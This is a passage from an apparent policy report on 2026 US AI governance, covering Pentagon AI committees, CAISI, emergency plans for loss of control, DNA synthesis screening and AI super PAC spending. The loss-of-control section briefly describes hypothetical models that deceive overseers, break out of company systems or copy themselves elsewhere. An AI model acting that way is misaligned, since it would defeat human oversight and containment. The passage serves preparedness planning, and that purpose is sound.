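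The committee has to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before it reports. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates who can write a report but can't settle disagreements between the services. Basumallik and colleagues were encouraged that Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to the defense secretary in March to ask for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. His letter suggested a focus on competition with China.

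The Pentagon's priorities may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of staff, because a committee that recommended caution would be advising leaders who have already decided against it. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not reliably do what people intend. The strategy also set up a board to remove whatever slows AI down.

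Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, made a more ambitious proposal in June. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would leave the steering committee's tasks unchanged and create a separate "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The initiative would run war games about AI crises and then write response plans, including how the Pentagon would work with developers and the operators of large computing clusters. It would also look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal powers. The officer would have to set measurable goals within 180 days, and later reports would have to explain any missed goals.

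Harrigan's amendment therefore contained much of what section 1535 lacks. It also directed the Pentagon to study whether it should build AGI itself in a secure, centralised project, so one bill can provide for both preparing for a technology and racing to acquire it. Filing an amendment with the House Rules Committee is only a request for a vote on it. The House and Senate drafts of the 2027 defence bill, as they stood in July, included provisions on autonomous weapons, the wider use of AI agents, and the reporting of AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon.

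### CAISI and the Super Intelligence Force

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden's executive order on AI. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but kept the institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CAISI still has no statute of its own, so a commerce secretary could reorganise or close it without Congress's approval.

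CAISI's annual budget of around $10 million would cover 40 employees if each cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, with nothing left for computing. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 proposed $100 million a year, but it would also have given the centre much more work, supervising developers' safety plans and audits.

Support for giving the centre a legal basis has been unusually broad. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profit groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to write the institute into law before the end of the year. Committees in both houses had approved bills to do so, but neither became law. Developers have an obvious interest in the centre, because it gives them expert testing that they can decline, and because a federal body that knows the subject might make state regulators seem unnecessary.

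The June 2026 draft then tied the centre's funding and legal basis to preemption, which unions and state lawmakers opposed. In July the FRONTIER Act gave supervision of developers to a new under secretary of commerce instead. Britain's plan for compulsory testing met similar opposition when ministers combined it with copyright. Both proposals had few opponents until they became part of larger packages.

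Trump created another body, the Super Intelligence Force, in a social media post on 4 October 2026. It coordinates the government's work on AI under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter gives it 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the effects of too much regulation. The group will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their safeguards. If it recommends such a rule, a preparedness measure will have led to a proposal for regulation under an administration that has mostly opposed it.

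The Pentagon's under secretary for research, Emil Michael, helps lead the force and by law also sits on the AI Futures Steering Committee. The two bodies' reports should arrive at about the same time, so he could at least stop them from contradicting each other. Democrats doubted the force would have much power. Lori Trahan objected that Congress had not authorised it. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* reported that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia welcomed Clayton's appointment but said nobody yet knew what authority he would have or whether he would review the most advanced models.

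### Emergency plans for loss of control

An emergency plan for loss of control would set out what officials should do if people could no longer adequately constrain a general-purpose AI system that was acting on its own. It would need to specify which warning signs count as an emergency, who declares one, whom the developer should call, who can order the computers switched off, and what to do if the system has already copied itself elsewhere.

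RAND later took up the planning that its 2024 assessment had set aside. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) divide the task into detection, escalation and containment, and find gaps in each. Governments and companies do not agree on the warning signs, and officials rely mainly on tests that developers run themselves. There is no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and other ordinary security tools may fail against a system that has already gained control of substantial resources.

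In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a hypothetical emergency in which a company uses a new model to speed up its AI research tenfold. Tests suggest that the model may soon be able to deceive its overseers and break out of the company's systems, but the company keeps using it because it fears a less careful rival. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to tell. The paper's proposals include a hotline with trained staff, regular interviews with employees, government inspectors inside the companies, a dedicated emergency unit, agreed triggers and regular drills.

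Willis and colleagues thought the possible disasters were too uncertain to plan responses to. Wasil and colleagues reply that governments already plan for terrorist attacks and pandemics without knowing the form or date of the next one. This argument holds for much of an emergency plan, because a list of contacts, a person with authority to act and a practised way of reaching data-centre operators would be useful in almost any scenario. The argument is weaker for containment, where the right response depends on what the system can do and where it is running.

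The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed how much depends on detection. OpenAI did not discover the attack for nearly two weeks, and a hotline or a drill would have made no difference in that time because nobody at the company knew about it. An inspector or an independent monitor might have noticed sooner, but developers have more reason to fight a law that requires inspectors because it would regulate them.

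| Part of the plan | Burden on developers | Position in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: tests, interviews, inspectors | Light if voluntary, heavy with inspectors on site | Voluntary federal testing; state laws on incident reports |
| Escalation: triggers, a hotline, an official in charge | Light | No published federal trigger for loss of control |
| Containment: shutting down systems and copies | Potentially heavy | Mostly left to developers; Congress has not passed the AI Kill Switch Act |
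| Practice: war games and drills | Light | Harrigan's amendment would require them of the Pentagon |

The measures that would burden developers least therefore take effect after someone has noticed a problem, so a government could adopt all of them and still discover a problem too late for them to help.

China has gone further than the United States in adding AI incidents to its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a standards committee issued guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advise companies on what to do before, during and after one. But the guidelines don't amount to a plan for loss of control. The paper finds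 that China's measures so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophe remains underdeveloped.

Europe and the American states have mostly adopted the reporting part of an emergency plan. The EU's code of practice, like the Californian and New York laws, sets reporting deadlines. The EU code allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules help officials find out what has happened, but they do not specify who would then act or how.

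### Why these measures go into defence bills

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Congress has passed most of its AI legislation as part of the annual defence bill, as Kraus observes. The 2026 bill ran to 1,259 pages and contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Because the bill is almost certain to pass, a small provision in it doesn't need its own debate or its own 60 votes in the Senate. Its sponsors mainly have to persuade the committee leaders who negotiate the final text, and those leaders have little reason to refuse a study or a committee that costs companies nothing.

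Defence bills have started important programmes this way. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped former Soviet states to secure and destroy their weapons, began as a proposed amendment to one. But being in a defence bill protects a provision only while it is too minor to put the whole bill at risk. Negotiators dropped preemption of state AI laws, which did put the bill at risk, from the same bill that created the steering committee.

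The defence-bill format does not explain everything that the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and section 1535 lack, because Congress can use a defence bill to authorise spending and impose duties on companies when enough members want to. The 2026 bill contained new rules on American investment in Chinese technology and authorised $150 million a year for two years to carry them out. According to Kraus, that was about nine times what the Treasury had requested in early 2024 for a similar programme. An authorisation only permits spending, and the money has to come from a separate appropriations bill. Section 1513 orders security standards for the AI systems that the Pentagon buys, and contractors will have to meet them.

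Deadlines are harder to enforce, because no official pays a fine when a department misses one. Congress can hold hearings, withhold money or demand answers, but only after someone notices the missed deadline. Section 1533, the provision on assessing the Pentagon's AI models, makes lapses easier to notice by requiring a briefing to Congress within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the creation of the assessment team. If section 1535 had the same requirement, Congress would have learned by early May 2026 whether the AI Futures Steering Committee existed.

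## Screening orders for synthetic DNA: few opponents and slow progress

The preparedness measures in the defence bills imposed requirements mainly on government departments. A law on screening orders for synthetic DNA would also impose requirements on companies, but hardly any on frontier developers. Several leading American DNA suppliers want such a law. In 2004 the geneticist George Church proposed screening every order, but by early December 2026 Congress had still not required it.

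### What screening involves and who pays for it

A researcher who needs a piece of DNA can send its sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and posts it. Some laboratories make their own DNA with benchtop synthesisers. Suppliers that screen orders compare each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is. If something looks wrong, they ask about the customer's institution and purpose before deciding whether to fill the order.

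AI developers like screening because it works whichever model a would-be attacker has consulted, while a developer's own precautions cover only its own models. A chatbot can explain biology but can't supply the DNA. Biosecurity groups wanted screening long before chatbots existed. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short fragment of the smallpox genome, designed to be as harmless as possible, and had it delivered to a house in London. Several suppliers formed a consortium that summer.

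Suppliers would be the first to pay for mandatory screening. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, report that screening has become a larger share of the cost of DNA, because manufacturing has become cheaper and expert reviewers have not. If a review costs $100, it adds 2 per cent to a $5,000 order but 20 per cent to a $500 one. A company that skips the review may therefore win the order. Gammack, who runs Ansa Biotechnologies, a supplier that screens, complains about this in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A law would cost his company little and less careful rivals more. Customers would probably pay part of this cost through higher prices, and some of that would be public money, because the government funds most American life-science research.

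### From voluntary guidance to a condition on research grants

The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance for suppliers in 2010. Five years later, a report from the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most suppliers followed it, and suggested that the government could strengthen it by requiring federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that did. The department began to review the guidance in 2018, let the review lapse, restarted it in August 2020 and finished in October 2023.

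Compliance was still uneven. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled disguised test orders related to the 1918 influenza virus. The suppliers' consortium called the test misleading, because the companies knew the orders came from well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The objection has some merit, since the test doesn't show what a stranger could have bought.

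President Biden's AI order of October 2023 finally took up the institute's idea. In April 2024 the White House science office released a framework that recipients of federal life-science funding would have to follow, according to ASPR's web page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers could vouch for their own compliance. The rule was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, with stronger enforcement. He also called for a strategy by November 2025 for research without federal money.

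The White House missed both deadlines, and for more than a year scientists and suppliers could not be sure which rules applied. Epstein and colleagues read Trump's order as rescinding the 2024 framework, perhaps leaving the 2023 voluntary guidance in place. On the official page, the government said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. As late as 2 October 2026, Ram warned suppliers in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* about a second stage of the framework. It was due eleven days later, and the promised instructions had not appeared.

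The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which campaigns for screening, describes it as considerably stronger than the framework in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal life-science money must buy only from certified suppliers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems instead of relying on companies' claims about them. Apart from limited offline use, a benchtop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

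The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A later administration can change it, and NIST's part depends on funding from Congress. The policy also leaves out private buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

### What binds anyone at the end of 2026

| Where | Measure | Does it make suppliers screen? |
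|---|---|---|
| United States | Older laws on dangerous pathogens, smallpox and exports | No, but making or shipping certain sequences without permission is illegal |
| United States | White House policy of November 2026 | Only those that want federally funded customers, and fully only from October 2027 |
| California | Law of 2022 on purchasing by state universities | No, but the California State University must have guidance on buying from careful suppliers |
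| Britain | Guidance of October 2024 | No, it is voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | It would if adopted, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue |

Neither the United States, Britain nor the EU has a general duty to screen synthetic DNA orders. The EU is closest to creating one, and Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect it to adopt the Biotech Act in 2027. They also note that a New Zealand bill that would require screening has stalled because of its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

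An American law could affect suppliers abroad. Buyers in the United States make 30 to 40 per cent of synthetic DNA purchases, and Mehta and Hopkins think a rule covering everyone who sells to them might reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers would want to keep those customers. But ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34 per cent, and China has no national guidance on screening. Some large Chinese suppliers, such as BGI, have joined the industry's consortium and say they screen orders.

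### The bills and the AI executives' letter

Members of Congress have introduced screening bills since 2023. One on voluntary standards cleared the House Science Committee by voice vote in April 2025, according to The Deep Dive's *The CEOs Behind ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini Just Warned Congress*. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the first bipartisan bill to bind private suppliers. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders and customers, and create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). By mid-November, NTI was asking sponsors to merge the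 two bills and pass the combined bill in the next Congress.

The most prominent appeal for a law was an open letter of 4 June 2026, reproduced in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank that helped organise the letter. The signatories included Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, the heads of AI at Microsoft and Meta, and executives of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience, Ansa and ATUM. The letter called for a law requiring suppliers to screen orders and keep records, so that investigators could trace a dangerous order that got through.

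The signers held different views on AI in general. They included Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, and Paul Graham, who founded Y Combinator, an opponent of SB 1047. The letter conceded that evidence on how much AI has already raised the danger is "genuinely mixed", but argued that the case for screening did not depend on that evidence. Three weeks later, Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the letter when he wrote to the White House science office about biological risks from AI.

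Mehta and Hopkins see a policy window, a moment when a recognised problem, a workable answer and favourable politics coincide. They count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. The increase is good evidence of attention, but the list includes letters, reports and bills that never became law. The only enacted statute on it is California's purchasing law.

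### Who objected

Most objections concern the details of screening. Suppliers, scientists and others who commented on the federal guidance warned about the cost of investigating false alarms and found the definition of a dangerous sequence ambiguous. Some said that makers of benchtop machines would have to track each machine throughout its life, and that the government had not explained how. Small suppliers are the most vulnerable to fixed costs, but they don't appear to have organised against the bills.

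These comments narrowed the rules. The April 2024 version of the framework covered any sequence found only in a regulated pathogen, while the final version that September covered only sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. The change may have been sensible, because fewer false alarms make screening cheaper.

A more basic objection is that screening achieves little. Some researchers regard it as largely for show, since universities already supervise dangerous work. Others have argued that making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as DNA. AI weakens the second argument if it can teach that skill, which is one reason the AI executives' opinion matters. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University welcomed the voluntary guidance in 2010 but advised against stricter oversight. In 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a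 day.

The clearest organised opposition was to the Maryland bill. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, argued for a federal rule instead of a patchwork of state rules, and the bill died within two months of its introduction. Five years later there was still no federal law. The council may have sincerely wanted one, but the effect of its argument was to protect suppliers from any rule. The 2026 letter instead called for states to act as well, based on existing federal and industry guidelines.

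### Rules for somebody else's industry

AI companies can easily support screening because the burden falls mainly on DNA suppliers, as ChinaTalk points out. Screening could also help developers argue that governments should control dangerous materials rather than regulate AI models. In Yandle's terms, the biosecurity groups would be the "Baptists", who support a rule on moral grounds, and the AI companies the "bootleggers", who support it because they benefit.

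The charge explains why the executives gave up little by signing, but it doesn't count against the policy. Biosecurity experts had recommended screening for years before these companies had anything to gain from it, and the suppliers who would pay for it asked for the same law. The letter's signers did not offer screening as a substitute for rules on AI. The charge would be much stronger if a developer cited screening as a reason to drop a duty to test its own models for biological dangers.

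If a screening law gave anyone a competitive advantage, it would be the large DNA suppliers, because they already screen and the law would mostly raise their rivals' costs. Mehta and Hopkins acknowledge this risk of regulatory capture, and suggest that public standards and a competitive market in outside screening services would let small suppliers comply without building their own systems. Existing free screening software lowers the cost further, though a small company would still need someone to investigate flagged orders.

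### Why agreement did not produce a law

Responsibility for screening has been split among several agencies. The health department wrote the guidance, the White House science office wrote the framework, NIST was to set technical standards and the Department of Homeland Security was to test whether screening worked. Neither NIST nor Homeland Security had finished when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Cotton–Klobuchar bill would put the Commerce Department in charge, so Congress could hold one official responsible.

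Agencies also lacked an agreed test of good screening. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, write that without such a test, governments hesitate to enforce a rule because they fear stifling innovation or favouring particular firms. An industry consortium set up in 2024 to agree on which sequences are dangerous had issued no standard by mid-2026.

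The change of administration explains much of the delay after January 2025, even though Biden and Trump both wanted screening. ARI's *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had urged Congress to put the rules into law to prevent this kind of "policy whiplash". But the change of administration cannot explain why the government took 13 years to update its first guidance.

Delay is harmful because the technology keeps changing. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, admit that screening could become less robust than they once hoped. They also know of nobody who works full-time on securing benchtop machines, so a cause can lack dedicated staff even when hundreds of eminent people have signed in support of it.

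Congress would have overcome these obstacles if voters had demanded action. In December 2004, three years after the anthrax letters, it made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission. It has felt no similar pressure over screening, which the public doesn't notice when it works.

### Healy and Malhotra on disaster spending

The best-known evidence that voters neglect prevention comes from *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009). They combined county returns from the US presidential elections of 1988 to 2004 with records of federal disaster spending and damage from natural disasters. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county after the government had spent more there. They compared each county with itself over time to remove the effect of lasting differences between counties,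 such as loyalty to one party.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster, but found no such reward for spending on preparedness. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. If they are right, a president who moves money from relief to preparedness reduces future damage but loses votes.

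The $15 figure is less certain than the finding about votes, because a few huge storms account for much of the damage in any period and officials don't choose at random which counties get preparedness money. The National Institute of Building Sciences, using engineering and economic models, estimated in 2019 that federal grants to reduce disaster damage saved $6 per dollar spent. Both figures concern hazards with long records in known places. Nobody has a comparable record of engineered pandemics, so we can't use either figure to estimate what a dollar spent on DNA screening would save.

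Sean Gailmard and John Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, question whether voters are short-sighted. In their mathematical model, voters can't tell useful prevention from a politician's wasteful favour to a contractor, but they can see whether relief is needed, because the disaster has already happened. Sensible voters may therefore distrust spending on prevention, and politicians who want to be re-elected provide too little of it. If they are right, trustworthy evidence that a measure works would help more than a campaign to frighten people. NIST's tests of screening systems could supply some of that evidence, though few voters will read the results.

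The study also looked at spending, whereas a screening law would work mainly by regulating suppliers. It suggests that a senator would win few votes by championing such a law, but it doesn't suggest that she would lose any. Because few voters pay attention to the issue, Congress can easily put the bill off, but it could also pass the bill quietly if committee leaders cared enough.

### Pandemic money after 2020

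Covid-19 gave pandemic preparedness the public attention that DNA screening has never had. Congress provided about $4.6 trillion to respond to the pandemic and its economic effects, but it was much less willing to pay for preventing future pandemics.

In September 2021 the Biden administration published a preparedness plan costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years. That November the House passed a large spending bill with about $10 billion for public health and preparedness, but the Senate never passed it. In March 2022 Biden asked for $88.2 billion over five years, less than 2 per cent of what the response to Covid-19 had cost, but Congress did not provide the money.

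Congress did make smaller funding increases through the ordinary budget. For 2023 it gave $950 million to the agency that pays companies to develop emergency vaccines and drugs, and $965 million to the national stockpile of medical supplies. The combined total was $325 million more than the year before, while one year's share of Biden's request would have been about $17.6 billion. Congress also created a White House office for pandemic preparedness in December 2022, but the second Trump administration left it almost without staff.

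This fits Healy and Malhotra's finding, but voters' indifference was not the only cause. Biden's request competed with other programmes at a time of high inflation, and many Republicans opposed any large new spending. These obstacles are smaller for DNA screening, because suppliers and their customers would bear most of the cost. Its supporters need a few committee leaders to spend some time on a cheap and popular bill. That may be easier than finding $88 billion, but they did not manage it in 2026.

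## The 2026 US midterms: AI money and AI voters

Congress could put off DNA screening because few voters would notice, but AI was a prominent issue by the elections of November 2026. Two networks of political committees with opposite aims had spent tens of millions of dollars on the congressional races, and dozens of towns were voting on data centres. The industry's network lost most of the close races it entered in November. It is harder to say what voters wanted, because they were angry mainly about data centres, which frontier safety laws do not stop.

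### How super PACs work

A candidate for Congress may accept only a few thousand dollars from each donor. A super PAC is exempt from that limit because it must stay independent of candidates. It buys its own advertisements, letters and text messages, and reports its donors and how much it has spent for or against each candidate to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

These reports have gaps. A non-profit can usually keep its donors' names private and pass money to a super PAC, whose filing then lists the non-profit as the donor. Advertisements that promote a policy without urging a vote for anyone can also be missing from the reports, and elections for state offices have their own disclosure rules.

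### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. It has a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic arm, Think Big, so it can have allies in Congress whichever party wins.

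Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, lead Public First, which wants stricter oversight and also has an arm for each party. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for his group (Los Angeles Times, *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC*, 2026). Anthropic is the largest known donor to Public First's non-profit, but it barred the non-profit from spending Anthropic's money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may matter less than it seems, because the group can use Anthropic's money for its other work and save more of its remaining funds for campaigns. Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

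Meta planned to spend on state elections instead, with $20 million for a California super PAC and $45 million for another, the American Technology Excellence Project. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, spent much less than either network and opposed candidates the industry liked.

Press totals for the two main networks differ widely. Scripps News reported the money raised. For spending, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit used Public First's own number. The Israeli article *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (ynet, 2026), which draws on Politico, gave lower spending totals for each side of the debate.

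| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised (Scripps News) | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent (NDTV Profit) | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Spent (ynet) | $27.9 million, for the industry's side as a whole | $44.4 million, for all groups that favour regulation |

FEC filings give a firmer total. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, White (2026) counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats by 3 November, with $50.2 million helping Democrats and $28.8 million helping Republicans. Bloomberg's totals for the two networks come to $117 million, which is $38 million more than White found for all AI super PACs. The difference probably includes state races, policy advertising and other costs that don't count as spending on a federal candidate. Leading the Future, for instance, spent over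 $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

Its accounts are also hard to reconcile from outside. If it raised $125 million and spent $54 million, it should have had about $71 million left, but it ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan. Some donors may never have paid what they promised, since Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million.

### The Bores primary

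Both networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for the open 12th District seat in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the party's June 2026 primary effectively decided who would hold the seat. Sledge's analysis of FEC records found that the networks spent $50.7 million on the year's congressional primaries, including $21.3 million (42 per cent) on this one. Stan puts the spending at more than $8.1 million against Bores and about $15 million for him.

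The advertisements against him had little to do with AI. Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company with contracts from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency carrying out President Trump's deportations. Think Big sent mailings and text messages urging Democrats to "Reject Bores' hypocrisy on ICE". Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of that work, and pointed out that Joe Lonsdale, one of its founders, was a donor to Leading the Future. In February he thought the attacks were helping him because the industry had been so open about its reasons for them.

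He finished second to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, and blamed AI "oligarchs". The attacks may well have cost him votes. But his supporters' network outspent his opponents' by nearly two to one, so if AI money decided the race, the smaller sum worked better, perhaps because voters remember an attack on a candidate's character more easily than praise. Factors unrelated to AI may also explain the result. Lasher had worked for Jerrold Nadler, the congressman giving up the seat, and had long experience in the city's Democratic politics.

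Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's network gained little in policy even if its money decided the race. The spending did show other legislators that writing an AI law might hurt them in an election. But the victory also hurt Leading the Future by provoking the network's opponents and some of its supporters. Brockman withdrew his second gift after many OpenAI employees objected. In mid-October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

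### Why the win rates mislead

Bloomberg counted wins for 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed and 10 of the 17 that Public First backed. Two of Leading the Future's races, including a Senate race in Mississippi, were still undecided, so its final total should be between 41 and 43. Its success rate would then be 85 to 90 per cent, compared with 59 per cent for Public First.

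A committee can have a high win rate without changing any votes. If it backs 40 candidates who each already have a 95 per cent chance of winning, it should expect 38 of them to win. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and many of the candidates it backed there had little record on AI. Such spending is usually meant to reward allies or make new ones.

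Leading the Future modelled itself on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

The national swing to the Democrats also distorts the win rates. They won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and exit polls reported by CBS News (2026) showed voters unhappy with the economy, the cost of living and Trump. Public First's lower rate partly reflects the Republicans it backed, several of whom lost. The swing would have made a group that backed only Democrats look very effective.

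### The contested races

Close contests are a better guide than totals. The table lists the main ones that AI groups entered. Most of the sums come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The figures for Montana and California's 34th District also draw on UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* and the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI.

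| Race | Spending by AI groups | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Annie Andrews (Democrat) |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Abdul El-Sayed (Democrat) |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Troy Jackson (Democrat) |
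| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Don Davis (Democrat) |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican). Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against him | Flint's Democratic opponent |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Manny Rutinel (Democrat) |
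| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Shomari Figures (Democrat) |
| California, 34th District | Guardrails Alliance: over $1 million against Jimmy Gomez (Democrat), $300,000 for Angela Gonzalez-Torres (Democrat) | Gonzalez-Torres |

Democrats won all seven contests between the two parties, regardless of which AI group paid for advertisements or which side it supported. Party predicts these results much better than AI money does. South Carolina was the industry's worst loss, since the state had not elected a Democratic senator in more than two decades. The result doesn't prove that the spending had no effect. Graham received 46.5 per cent of the vote, and she might have received 45 without the advertisements.

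Only the race in California's 34th District avoids this problem, because both candidates were Democrats. The incumbent, Gomez, lost after a group that wants AI regulation spent over $1 million against him. But he was already vulnerable, having beaten another Democratic challenger by less than three percentage points in 2022. One race also isn't enough to separate the effect of the money from the appeal of the challenger.

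### What campaign money can do

Experiments suggest that such spending rarely changes general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, which compared voters a campaign reached with similar voters it left alone. Their best estimate of the effect on which candidate people chose was zero. By November most people know which party they support. Contact had more effect in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and on ballot measures, where the ballot shows no party.

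Television advertising may do somewhat better. In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found that it moved votes, and more of them in races for lower offices than in presidential races. Voters know less about candidates for lower offices, so they have more to learn from an advertisement.

Leading the Future seems to have reasoned the same way. It put $27.4 million into primaries, where it thought money did most to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. Fairshake and the other crypto super PACs also had their best results in primaries. About $31 million of the $48.5 million they spent on competitive primaries and runoffs backed winners, while in November Fairshake lost three of its four competitive races. The Bores race was a primary, so it was the kind of race in which spending is most likely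 to matter.

Donors may also influence legislators with money they never spend, an idea Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan (2013) called *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*. For example, a legislator might decide not to sponsor an audit bill because she expects a super PAC to respond by spending $8 million to support her opponent. The super PAC then keeps its money, and no filing records what happened. It has to carry out the threat only occasionally to keep it credible. On this theory, the spending against Bores would serve as a warning to other legislators.

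Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation said in February that members of both parties were "scared" that AI companies would repeat what Fairshake did in 2024, when it spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who led the Senate Banking Committee. Calidas talks to legislators as part of his job, so he should know their views, though his group also benefits if people believe that the industry bullies Congress.

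Legislators' actions are less consistent with fear. Members of both parties introduced AI safety bills in September 2026, two months before the midterms and while Leading the Future still had money to use against them. Some of the politicians it helped also took independent positions. Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, endorsed state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". This evidence can't settle whether fear deterred legislators, because there is no record of the bills they were too afraid to write. A researcher could look for the effect by comparing members in safe seats with members in vulnerable ones, before and after August 2025.

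The threat was probably weaker after November than before it. Brown won a Senate seat again, although crypto groups had spent $64 million to stop him. Legislators who support AI rules now also have a network that may defend them, which crypto's critics lacked in 2024. Bores lost despite its support, but legislators deciding whether to sponsor a bill no longer have to assume that all the AI money will be spent against them. Leading the Future has said it will spend again in 2028.

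### What the exit polls asked

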